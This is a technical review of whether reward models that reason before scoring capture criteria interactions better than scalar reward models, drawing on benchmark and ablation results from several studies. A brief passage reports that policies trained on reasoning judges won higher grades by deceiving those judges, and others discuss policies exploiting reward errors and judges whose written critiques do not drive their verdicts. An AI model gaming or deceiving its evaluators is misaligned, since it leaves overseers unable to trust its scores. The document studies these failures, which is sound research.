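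A generative judge can also learn to answer without reasoning first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges trained on labelled examples to give only the answer against judges trained with GRPO to reason before answering.

### Branch-and-rethink: weighting in words

The branch-and-rethink model of Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, makes the choice of what matters an explicit step. It reads a prompt and two responses and writes its trace in two passes:

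$$z_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2), \qquad z_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, z_1),$$

where $\pi$ is the judge.

In the first pass, the judge picks one to three qualities from a list of eight: information accuracy, computational precision, logical reasoning, implementation capability, safety awareness, completeness, instruction adherence and clarity. It then lists the critical issues it finds in each response, focusing on the chosen qualities.

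In the second pass, the judge re-reads the responses with those notes and applies one of three orders of priority. For factual and technical questions, the order is correctness, process, then presentation. For creative work, it is the user's intent, the quality of the content, then creativity. For tasks with strict constraints, it is adherence, content, then clarity. The judge then names the better response.

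Jiao and colleagues give an example in which the judge compares two C++ functions that should return the numbers with no even digits. In the first pass, the judge selected implementation, precision and instruction adherence as criteria and found no critical issue in either response. In the second pass, it applied the order for technical questions. Both functions were correct, so the judge preferred the response with a working main function over the one whose main function was commented out.

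The first pass selects qualities in words, much as a gate weights them with numbers, but its selection is based on the responses as well as the prompt. For the same question, it can focus on safety for one pair of answers and on clarity for another. On RM-Bench it selected 2.5 qualities on average, including safety awareness in 91% of the safety comparisons and implementation capability in 94% of the coding ones. However, a gate based only on the topic could do the same, so these figures aren't evidence that the judge's selection depends on the responses.

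If each quality is either good or bad, an additive score that gives 4 points for correctness, 2 for process and 1 for presentation produces exactly the same ranking as the order of priority for technical questions. The interaction comes from switching between orders as the prompt changes. This suits the expert-and-child example better than the confidence example. Given two wrong answers, one hedged and one confident, the judge would rate them equal on correctness and perhaps on process, and might then prefer the confident one for its presentation. To avoid this, the judge would have to list unjustified confidence as a critical issue in the first pass without being told to, since the instructions for that pass mention factual errors and misinformation but not overconfidence.

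Jiao and colleagues compared branch-and-rethink's traces with those of RRM-32B, one of the Reward Reasoning Models published earlier in 2025, which writes a single broad assessment. On coding tasks, about 25% of RRM-32B's words were about implementation, while over 75% of branch-and-rethink's were about implementation or computational precision. Much of that focus follows from the instruction to choose at most three qualities. Word counts measure what a trace covers, which may differ from what determines the verdict.

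In training, a correct verdict gets a reward of 0, a wrong one −10, and a trace that breaks the required format −100. Both passes get the same reward for the verdict. When Jiao and colleagues removed the format penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and write little more than the answer. Rewarding the verdict alone evidently doesn't make a judge reason, and enforcing a format only ensures that the judge writes some text where the reasoning should be.

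They also tried rewarding the first pass by how much the reward changed when the judge had it. Of the rewards they tested, this came closest to rewarding a trace for affecting the verdict. But it nearly doubled the computation, and the signal was too sparse and erratic for stable training.

### LatentRM: a trace trained to help the score

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentRM, which uses two copies of a language model. The first writes a reasoning trace containing rubrics, plus an evaluation and a score from 0 to 10 for each response. The second, which has a scalar head, reads the prompt, the responses and the trace. The head scores each response from the vector just before its written score, so the two scores can differ. LatentRM rewards traces that make the head's prediction more accurate.

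"Latent" means that the data don't include the trace. For a comparison in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, both copies learn to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w(z) - s_l(z)\big)\big],$$

where $s_w(z)$ and $s_l(z)$ are the head's scores after trace $z$. The scalar model learns by ordinary gradient descent. The writer samples eight traces per prompt, and the reward for each is the log-probability that the scalar model then gives to the recorded preference. Subtracting the group's mean gives the advantage. With four traces, the calculation might look like this:

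| Probability of the recorded preference | Log-probability | LatentRM's advantage | Advantage if only the verdict counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.41 | +0.25 |
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.29 | +0.25 |
| 60% | −0.51 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.69 | −0.75 |

A right-or-wrong reward is the same for the first three traces, but LatentRM gives a higher reward to those that make the scalar model more certain of the right choice. In the confidence example, a trace showing that both answers are wrong could earn a high reward without mentioning tone, if the scalar model has learned to penalise confidence when the trace contains the word "wrong". The interaction would then arise in the second copy's backbone, and the text would supply only the fact that both answers are wrong.

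LatentRM's objective averages the logarithms of the probabilities from each trace, whereas the loss for a mixture of experts takes the logarithm of the average probability. If two traces assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the recorded preference, LatentRM's loss is 1.20, while the mixture's would be 0.69. Each trace therefore has to predict the preference well on its own, which leaves traces less room than experts to specialise in conflicting preferences.

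Standard methods for latent variables would train another model to write traces with the label as input. Lee and colleagues decided against this, partly to avoid the extra training and partly because such a model could learn to produce a spurious justification for any label. The model that writes their traces is not given the label, which removes one source of spurious justifications.

They also found that the scalar head often ranked the responses correctly when the written marks ranked them wrongly. They take this as a sign that the head uses the reasoning as evidence and doesn't just copy the marks. This is plausible, but the head also has access to the responses themselves, so it may sometimes succeed by ignoring the reasoning.

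### Z-Reward: keeping the judgment and dropping the trace

Writing a trace is slow. Jiao and colleagues measured 9.5 seconds per comparison for their eight-billion-parameter model and 0.015 seconds for a scalar model of similar size. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by using the trace only in training. Its models score machine-generated images for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well they match the prompt.

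A teacher model with 27 billion parameters writes a reasoning trace and then assigns a probability to each mark from 1 to 5. The score is the expected mark. For example, probabilities of 10% for 3, 70% for 4 and 20% for 5 give 4.1. This keeps differences that a written mark would lose, since scores of 3.8 and 4.2 may both appear in the text as 4.

Jin and colleagues train the teacher with GRPO and two additional losses. The first raises the probability of the score that human annotators gave. The second trains the teacher so that the difference between its scores for two images made from the same prompt matches the difference between the annotators' scores. They chose this second loss over the Bradley-Terry loss, which can keep widening the gap between two scores after the ranking is right. Matching the size of the gap also helps the teacher learn interactions that change how much a feature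 matters without reversing its effect.

A student with nine billion parameters then learns to predict the teacher's probabilities without any trace, by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{teacher}}(s \mid x, y, z)\,\|\,q_{\text{student}}(s \mid x, y)\big),$$

a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the student doesn't see $z$, its best fit is the average of the teacher's distributions over traces. Suppose half the teacher's traces for an image mention a malformed hand and lead to a mark of 2, while the others miss it and lead to a mark of 4. The student should then give each mark a probability of 50%, for a score of 3. It produces one token where a reasoning model of the same size writes about 750.

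If the teacher's traces make one feature's value depend on another, the student can learn that interaction as a direct mapping from input to score. The student's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the teacher's, so a direct scorer can evidently represent most of the information in the teacher's judgments on this task. For such interactions, the trace would mainly produce better training targets.

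It is less certain that the teacher's judgments come from its traces. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the additional losses may sometimes make the final score depend more on direct supervision than on the reasoning. They think this happens in a minority of cases and suggest adding checks that the score and the reasoning agree. In those cases, the student learns a judgment that the teacher could have made without writing a trace.

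## Does reasoning before scoring capture interactions that a scalar head misses?

Reasoning before scoring helps reward models find errors, especially in mathematics, and reduces the influence of length and formatting. A model can make both improvements without learning new interactions. Most comparisons that hold the backbone and training data fixed use pairs that an additive scorer could rank correctly. In a crossed test of judges trained to reason, one judge's average accuracy rose while its ability to apply conflicting criteria fell by half.

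### What differs between models on a leaderboard

Jiao and colleagues compared their branch-and-rethink models with published reward models on three benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Model | How it scores | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar head | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-14B | Trace, then verdict | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
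| RM-R1-DS-Distill-14B | Trace, then verdict | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | Two-pass trace, then verdict | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter scalar model scores 3 points higher than branch-and-rethink on RewardBench but 15 points lower on RM-Bench. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the two responses in a pair can differ in many ways. In RM-Bench, both responses come from the same language model, one contains a subtle error, and style varies independently of correctness. RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios and reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

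RM-Bench varies style separately from correctness, but the correct answer is always the better one, so the benchmark doesn't test for an interaction between them. Suppose a score gives $a$ points for correctness and $b$ points for an elaborate style. The correct answer leads by $a+b$ on the easy part, where it is the more elaborate one, by $a$ when the styles match, and by $a-b$ on the hard part, where it is the plainer one. An additive scorer gets all of these pairs right if $a$ is larger than $b$. A reasoning model could therefore gain 15 points of accuracy by finding more errors or giving less credit for style, without any interaction between correctness and style.

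The models also differ in much more than whether they reason. The two versions of RM-R1 in the table both write traces and differ mainly in their starting language model, yet their RM-Bench scores are 5.4 points apart. When Jiao and colleagues removed HelpSteer3, one of their four training datasets, the RMB score fell by 4.4 points, and removing one from Skywork instead lowered it by 5.0. Both drops are larger than the 4.2-point RMB gap between branch-and-rethink and the 70-billion-parameter scalar model, so a difference in training data could explain that gap. A data difference of that kind is less likely to explain the RM-Bench gap, because removing HelpSteer3 lowered the RM-Bench score by only 1.5 points.

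The two models use very different amounts of computation. On the same hardware, the 14-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink model takes 15.9 seconds per comparison, while the scalar model takes 0.25 seconds even though it is five times as large. More computation doesn't guarantee a better judge, though. JudgeLRM-7B, which also reasons first, averaged 64.3 across the three benchmarks, lower than any scalar model in the comparison.

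Jiao and colleagues' ablations control for more. Without the second pass, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points on RMB. With two passes but no initial choice of qualities, it lost up to 2.8 points. Models trained to take three or four passes did worse than the two-pass model, so longer traces apparently don't help by themselves. This is some evidence that not just any extra text would have produced the gain.

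However, all of these variants still reason, so the ablations compare ways of reasoning and include no judge trained to answer directly. The closest is the model that learned to skip its reasoning trace once the format penalty was removed. It scored lower than the full version, but removing the penalty also made the training signal less clear, because a badly formatted trace and a wrong verdict then received the same penalty.

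### A generative model that doesn't reason

A reasoning judge differs from a scalar model in both its reasoning trace and its output format, and the format alone can make a large difference. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 400,000 comparisons. Their generative model reads the prompt and both responses, then predicts a single token, "A" or "B", without writing any reasoning.

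| Backbone | Output | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Scalar score | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | "A" or "B" | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Scalar score | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | "A" or "B" | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The scalar models did better on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, while the generative models did better on two unfamiliar benchmarks, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. The generative models led by about 6 points on RewardBench, and none of that lead can come from a reasoning trace. If another study finds a similar gap between a scalar model and a reasoning judge, the trace may have contributed very little.

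The two models' computation is much more closely matched here than in Jiao and colleagues' comparison. The generative model judges each pair in both orders to offset position bias, so it processes up to about twice as much text as the scalar model, but neither model gets extra serial steps.

Wang and colleagues think the scalar models overfit because the pairwise loss gives them such a strong signal, while the longer, noisier inputs force the generative models to generalise. Their own algebra makes the loss a less likely cause. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the model's output values for the correct letter and the wrong one. They train the final version of GRAM with label smoothing, which assigns a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability to the wrong letter. The loss is then

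$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\Delta,$$

because $\log\sigma(-\Delta)=\log\sigma(\Delta)-\Delta$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, as for the generative models in the table, only the Bradley-Terry loss remains. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss is lowest at $\Delta=\log 9$, about 2.2, so the model has no reason to keep widening the gap after that. Label smoothing on its own raised the larger model's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points.

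The more important differences are probably that the generative model sees both responses together and keeps its pretrained output layer, whereas a scalar head starts from random weights. Scalar training may also damage useful knowledge in the backbone. One result is consistent with this: adding a text-generation loss to the 8B scalar model raised its RewardBench score to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap. But with the smaller backbone, the same addition lowered the score to 71.2%.

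The complete GRAM method adds an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to generate both responses from the prompt without any preference labels. With this stage, the larger model reached 85.1% on RewardBench. The generative format and the extra training together raised accuracy by 11 points over the scalar baseline, without using written reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether rankings reversed when the context changed, so it isn't clear whether any of this gain reflects new interactions.

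### Adding a trace to the same backbone

Liu and colleagues collected nine comparisons from two earlier studies in which a scalar verifier and a generative one shared a base model. Each verifier helped choose among a language model's candidate solutions. The generative verifier led to more correct answers in all nine, by 2 to 9 percentage points. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved about 39% of a set of hard mathematics problems with the scalar verifier and 44.6% with the generative one. Many of the values are approximate because they come from published graphs. The 3-point lead on a 2024 mathematics competition amounts to one problem out of 30.

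These comparisons didn't hold compute equal, since the generative verifiers write long traces and may average over many of them. They also measure only whether the chosen answer is correct, so the best possible scorer needs just one feature, correctness. Liu and colleagues note that a language model's ability to judge mathematics and code is closely related to its ability to solve such problems. That suggests the gain comes from working out the answer.

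Lee and colleagues ran a more complete comparison to test LatentRM. All their models started from the same four-billion-parameter language model and had access to the same 43,201 training examples. They measured performance on familiar data with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. PPE Correctness is a set of difficult questions with checkable answers.

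| Model | Familiar data ($\tau$) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, no trace | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trace and written marks, before training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Trace and written marks, after training | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Trace and scalar head, separate training goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

As in the GRAM experiment, the scalar model beat the trained generative model on familiar data and lost to it on an unfamiliar benchmark. But the scalar model won by 1.8 points on PPE Correctness, so a trace doesn't always help a model generalise. The fourth row suggests that the written marks are part of the problem. The model in that row also learns to write traces that lead to good marks, but a scalar head reads the trace and produces the final score. This raised accuracy on PPE Correctness by 7.9 points.

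Most of the reasoning trace's gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics. Compared with the scalar model, the trained generative model gained 19.8 points on mathematics, 3.1 on chat and 1.4 on code, and lost 1.7 on safety. The original language model, prompted to reason but not yet trained as a judge, had already gained 13.9 points on mathematics. A model that can already solve a problem has an advantage in judging answers to it.

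The rest of the pattern fits a smaller bonus for style. We can check this roughly by assuming that all pairs within each part of RM-Bench have the same score gap, and using the Bradley-Terry model to convert accuracies to gaps. In the table, $a$ is the average gap across the three parts, and $b$ is half the difference between the easy and hard gaps.

| Model | Easy | Matching styles | Hard | Correctness, $a$ | Style, $b$ |
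|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, no trace | 86.7% | 78.7% | 61.6% | 1.22 | 0.70 |
| Trace and written marks, before training | 86.9% | 79.7% | 66.7% | 1.32 | 0.60 |
| Trace and written marks, after training | 86.2% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 1.50 | 0.34 |
| LatentRM | 83.5% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 1.57 | 0.08 |

Two numbers per model, a weight for correctness and a bonus for style, reproduce all three accuracies to within 2 points. LatentRM gives correctness somewhat more weight than the scalar model does and gives almost no bonus for style. This makes it less likely to prefer a wrong answer because it is long and well formatted, but an additive scorer could improve in the same way. The calculation doesn't rule out an interaction between style and correctness. Testing for one would require comparing plain and elaborate versions of the same answer, for both a right answer and a wrong one.

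The results for instruction following within PPE Correctness are more relevant to prompt-response interactions, because whether a response follows instructions depends on the prompt. The scalar model was right 64.1% of the time on this subset, and the four models with traces did worse, at 52.3% to 56.3%. Written marks can't fully explain the gap, since two of those four models use a scalar head. Perhaps the traces miscount words or misapply exact constraints, and the head's score reflects those errors.

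LatentRM has other advantages over the scalar baseline besides its trace. It uses two copies of the backbone, the first of which can write up to 8,192 tokens, and both copies see all the candidate responses together, while the baseline scores each response alone. Wang and colleagues' generative model did well on unfamiliar data by reading responses side by side without a trace, so Lee and colleagues' experiment needs a control in which LatentRM's scalar head sees all the candidates but no reasoning. Their main comparisons include neither this control nor one that swaps traces between pairs, which would be easy because a separate model writes the trace. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the 0.2-point difference between the last two models on PPE Correctness is weak evidence that one is better.

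### Judging the same pair by different criteria

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested something much closer to an interaction. It gave judges two responses to a question about an image and asked which was better on one criterion at a time. A response might describe the image more completely but invent some details, so it should win on completeness and lose on factual accuracy. This is a crossed design because the criterion changes while the two responses stay the same.

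Three people labelled each criterion for each pair, and Xiong and colleagues mostly kept pairs on which the criteria conflicted. The benchmark has 425 pairs of responses and 782 conflicts between two criteria. It covers open-ended tasks, such as describing images, and reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems with diagrams. Xiong and colleagues kept a pair from the reasoning tasks only if both final answers were correct or both were wrong. A judge therefore can't succeed just by working out the answer and choosing the response that matches it, although finding errors in the reasoning still helps with some criteria.

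One of their measures is the share of conflicts in which the judge gets both criteria right. As in other crossed tests with two responses, a judge that ignores the criterion scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with three judges that other researchers trained from it. All four write a justification before giving a verdict.

| Model | Average accuracy, open-ended | Average accuracy, reasoning | Conflicts resolved, open-ended | Conflicts resolved, reasoning |
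|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 55.3% | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| R1-Reward | 55.8% | 54.5% | 20.4% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7% | 53.2% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2% | 59.5% | 8.4% | 13.2% |

Average accuracy can be misleading. On the reasoning tasks, UnifiedReward's average was 4.2 points higher than the original model's, but it resolved only about half as many conflicts. Training made it better at choosing generally good responses, but also more likely to choose the same response whatever the criterion. R1-Reward did slightly better than the original model on open-ended conflicts and slightly worse on reasoning ones. Only the original model beat guessing on either kind of conflict, and by less than a point, so it showed little interaction that training could have removed.

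The likely cause is the training data, which label one response as better overall. A judge can predict such labels without using the criteria, and writing a justification first doesn't change that. Pitis and colleagues found a similar pattern in scalar models trained on criteria that seldom changed which response was better. An obvious next experiment would be to train a reasoning judge on reversed labels.

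Improving a model's general reasoning didn't help either. Xiong and colleagues tested three other models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that reinforcement learning had made better at tasks such as mathematics and charts. On the reasoning tasks, these models detected and resolved fewer conflicts between criteria than the original model did. The training rewarded correct answers, so it could make a model better at finding errors but less responsive to the criterion.

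Larger models resolved many more conflicts, which shows that generative judges can represent these interactions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason at length, resolved 65.8% of the conflicts on reasoning tasks, compared with 55.2% for GPT-4o, which isn't. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o resolved slightly more, 44.9% compared with 43.1%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways and both wrote justifications. Xiong and colleagues tested models available in 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

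Extra computation can also improve results on a crossed test. Taking the majority verdict from several o4-mini judgments of each item raised the share of pairs with every criterion judged correctly from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended tasks and from 53.2% to 57.9% on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o gained a similar amount, but most other models had inconsistent results.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

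A reasoning trace can make the value of confidence depend on correctness only if the model finds the error and changes its judgment because of it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that language models often fail at the second step. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked for an estimate. One source supports its figure with valid statistics in some versions and impossible ones in others.

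For example, a source reports a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A valid interval for that sample size would be more than 3 percentage points wide. Like the confident tone in the confidence example, precise statistics should make a sound claim more persuasive and a flawed one less so.

The models mostly treated both kinds alike. When the source disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics gave it about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the claim with the impossible interval by itself, they almost always identified the specific flaw. In the conversation, they seldom mentioned it, and they often endorsed the source even when they did:

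| Model | Identifies the flaw in isolation | Questions the statistic in the conversation | Still endorses the source after questioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 29% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 24% | 77% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of traces in which the model noticed the flaw but still gave its endorsement. The remaining traces, in which the model questioned the statistic and withheld its endorsement, make up about 15% of the total for Sonnet and 5% for the other two. In one trace, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still decided to give the source significant weight, so a reader who saw only the criticism would have misjudged the verdict.

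Pradhan and Goley found the same failure with and without written reasoning. Experiments on the internals of one model, Qwen 32B, also show that before it writes anything, it responds to methodical-sounding language, and responds about equally to valid and impossible statistics. Reasoning doesn't correct this initial response.

They also varied how many of the other sources agreed with the one under test. How that source presented its evidence mattered most when no other source agreed with it, and much less when the majority did. This is an interaction, but their main measure becomes less sensitive as agreement grows, which would produce some of the same pattern. The experiments on Qwen's internals are better evidence of an interaction, because the presentation's influence on the model's output also fell as agreement increased.

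Would explicit instructions help? Pradhan and Goley tried asking the models to verify the statistics, and also gave them a checklist that named the exact checks needed. They conclude that these prompts produced general scepticism, since models that came to trust impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. But an interaction depends on the *difference* between the two. Their index of reliance is 0 when a model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 when it matches the source under test. Subtracting the index for impossible statistics from the index for valid ones gives:

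| Model | No extra instruction | Asked to verify | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

With the checklist, the difference grew for all six models. The models still relied far too much on impossible statistics, and some relied on them more than before. Even so, naming the relevant check seems to have made the models' reliance on a statistic depend more on whether it was valid. A reward model that writes the right rubric for itself might benefit similarly, but it would first have to identify which check matters.

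None of these models is a reward model, and estimating a number from several sources is a different task from scoring a response. More importantly, none had learned this task from labelled verdicts, which can teach a judge to act on the flaws it finds. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a sensible criticism in a trace determined the verdict, but it can't show how often a trained reward model gives a verdict that doesn't follow from its criticisms.

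### What a model that scores directly can keep

If a model that scores without a trace matches one that reasons, the trace isn't needed at scoring time, whatever it contributed to training. Jin and colleagues come close to showing this with Z-Reward. They measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two images was better:

| Training method | Writes reasoning before scoring | 27B model | 9B model |
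|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores only | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RewardDance | No | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| GRPO with direct losses on the scores | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Copying the 27B teacher's reasoning | Yes | – | 83.1% |
| Copying the 27B teacher's scores | No | – | 88.6% |

At 27 billion parameters, the reasoning model trained with GRPO beat RewardDance, the better of the two non-reasoning baselines, by 1.8 points. Adding direct losses on the scores gained another 3.5 points. The losses therefore account for more of the final lead than the switch from RewardDance to GRPO, and they might also help a model without reasoning. At 9 billion parameters, the GRPO model did slightly worse than RewardDance. Jin and colleagues think the smaller model's weak reasoning limited what it could learn by exploring on its own.

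The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the reasoning trace, because both students have the same backbone and teacher. The student that copied only the scores was 5.5 points more accurate than the one that copied the reasoning. The comparison isn't perfect, since the score-copying student gets a much more informative training signal about the scores. But it shows that a model with no trace can be far more accurate than an ordinary non-reasoning baseline. The nine-billion-parameter model trained only on human scores, which also writes no reasoning, was 14 points less accurate than the score-copying student.

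The source of those 14 points is less clear. The student learned from a larger model, and it learned probabilities for every possible mark instead of a single human score. Either difference could help even if the teacher's reasoning had no effect. Jin and colleagues could isolate the effect of reasoning by training another student on score distributions from a 27-billion-parameter teacher that doesn't reason. If that student did just as well relative to its own teacher, the reasoning would matter only by making the teacher more accurate.

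The student is a little further behind its teacher than its overall accuracy suggests. On pairs where people's scores differed by more than half a point, the student was wrong 2.0% of the time and the teacher 1.2%. The student's scores also correlated slightly less with people's scores, at 0.74 compared with 0.76 for the teacher's.

The student could also lose an interaction with only a small drop in average accuracy. Suppose an interaction decides 1.8% of the pairs, and the teacher gets all of these right while the student guesses. The student would get half of them wrong and lose 0.9 points overall, which is about the gap that Jin and colleagues found. Scoring the same images under prompts that favour different images would show whether the student had kept the interaction.

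## Do the gains survive when a policy is trained on the reward?

Some of the gains survive, but ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of how many. Policies trained on reasoning judges often score higher than policies trained on scalar rewards when other language models grade them. In one study, they got those higher scores by deceiving the judges. None of the studies checks whether the policy learned an intended feature interaction from its reward.

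### Why correct rankings aren't enough

A benchmark tests a reward model on fixed responses, but in training the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well. Many training methods limit this by penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under such a penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

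where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a child asks a question, 1% of the starting policy's replies are highly technical, and the reward scores these 5 points above all the others by mistake. With $\beta = 1$, their share rises to $0.01e^5/(0.01e^5+0.99)$, or 60%. A benchmark that included technical replies at their original rate would barely register the error.

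Training can also go wrong when the judge ranks every response correctly. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order. Suppose the policy writes all four answers from the confidence example, and a judge compares each with a reference answer whose quality lies between the two hedged ones. If the judge is always right and almost certain, its probabilities are all close to 0 or 1:

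| Answer | True value | Advantage from true values | Advantage from number of wins in the group | Advantage from near-certain probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 3 | +1.27 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Correct, hedged | 1 | +0.35 | +0.45 | +1 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | −0.12 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Wrong, confident | −3 | −1.50 | −1.34 | −1 |

In the last column, confidence doesn't change the reward for either correct or wrong answers. The judge captures the interaction between confidence and correctness, but the reward no longer reflects it. Counting how many of the other answers each answer beats restores the interaction.

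DPO-style training methods avoid this problem because they need only a preference between the two responses in each pair. *CE-RM* (2026) notes that researchers usually test generative reward models with these methods, since most of these models compare pairs.

### Ranking against scoring

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that a generative reward model's advantage in ranking mostly disappeared when they used it to train a policy. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 comparisons with the same three-billion-parameter backbone. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then used each to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's, the policy trained with the generative model won 31.4% of the time and the one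 trained with the scalar model won 30.5%.

The generative model also learned from people's written reasons for their preferences, so the comparison isn't fully matched. The extra data should have helped it, which makes its small gain more surprising.

Wang and colleagues blame the way the judge's verdict was converted into a reward. The reward was the probability that the judge preferred the sampled response to a reference response from the current policy. Once the judge's reasoning trace has reached a conclusion, this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judged responses one at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability also measures how sure the judge is, which can differ from how much better the response is. For example, a judge may be 99% sure that a reply with one extra typo is worse, even though the difference in quality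 is small.

The remedy uses only the judge's rankings. In one version, the judge compares the eight responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. In the other, the judge compares each response with eight "anchor" responses from a fixed policy. The judge can also vote several times on each pair. If its preferences within a group form a cycle, an algorithm looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

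These results use the three-billion-parameter reward models and policies that reason before answering. WildBench also tests open-ended chat, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Judge's probability | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
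| Judge's probability, no trace | 32.4 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 43.0 |
| Judge's probability, with majority voting | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per pair | 37.5 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 48.4 |

The majority-voting row controls for computation, since it uses as many judge calls as the ranking methods without extra votes. Counting wins within the group gained 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, and the extra calls account for 1.4 of them. Averaging the probabilities over the same number of calls scored 30.1, worse than a single call. With eight-billion-parameter reward models, anchors and voting raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8 to 41.3. So how verdicts are converted into rewards matters a lot, at least for open-ended chat.

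The experiment has no control that also converts the scalar model's scores to ranks. This control would add almost no compute, because sorting eight scores takes no further calls to the model. If the scalar model improved as much, the gain would come mostly from using ranks rather than from the generative judge.

Counting wins also discards information. A consistent judge gives eight responses 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they differ enormously or hardly at all. *EnGRICH* (2026) has the same limitation. It runs a tournament among $K$ responses and gives the one ranked $\rho$ a reward of

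$$1 - \frac{\rho - 1}{K - 1},$$

so first place always earns 1 and last place 0. Even spacing does little harm when an interaction reverses the order of two responses, but it can hide one that only changes the size of the gap. Anchors keep some of that information, because more of them fall between two responses that are further apart.

### Policy training with the three remedies

Lee and colleagues found a clearer gain from reasoning when they tested LatentRM. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on each of several rewards, then had another language model compare the policies' responses to 200 prompts from each of five datasets. After a correction for length, the policy trained on LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on a scalar reward, 56.9% with the untrained policy and 51.5% with the policy trained on a generative model's written scores.

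The scalar-trained policy did slightly worse against LatentRM's policy than the untrained one did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, meaning the policy exploited errors in the reward. But the difference is only 1.6 points, about the standard error of each figure, so the result is better evidence that scalar training didn't help than that it did harm.

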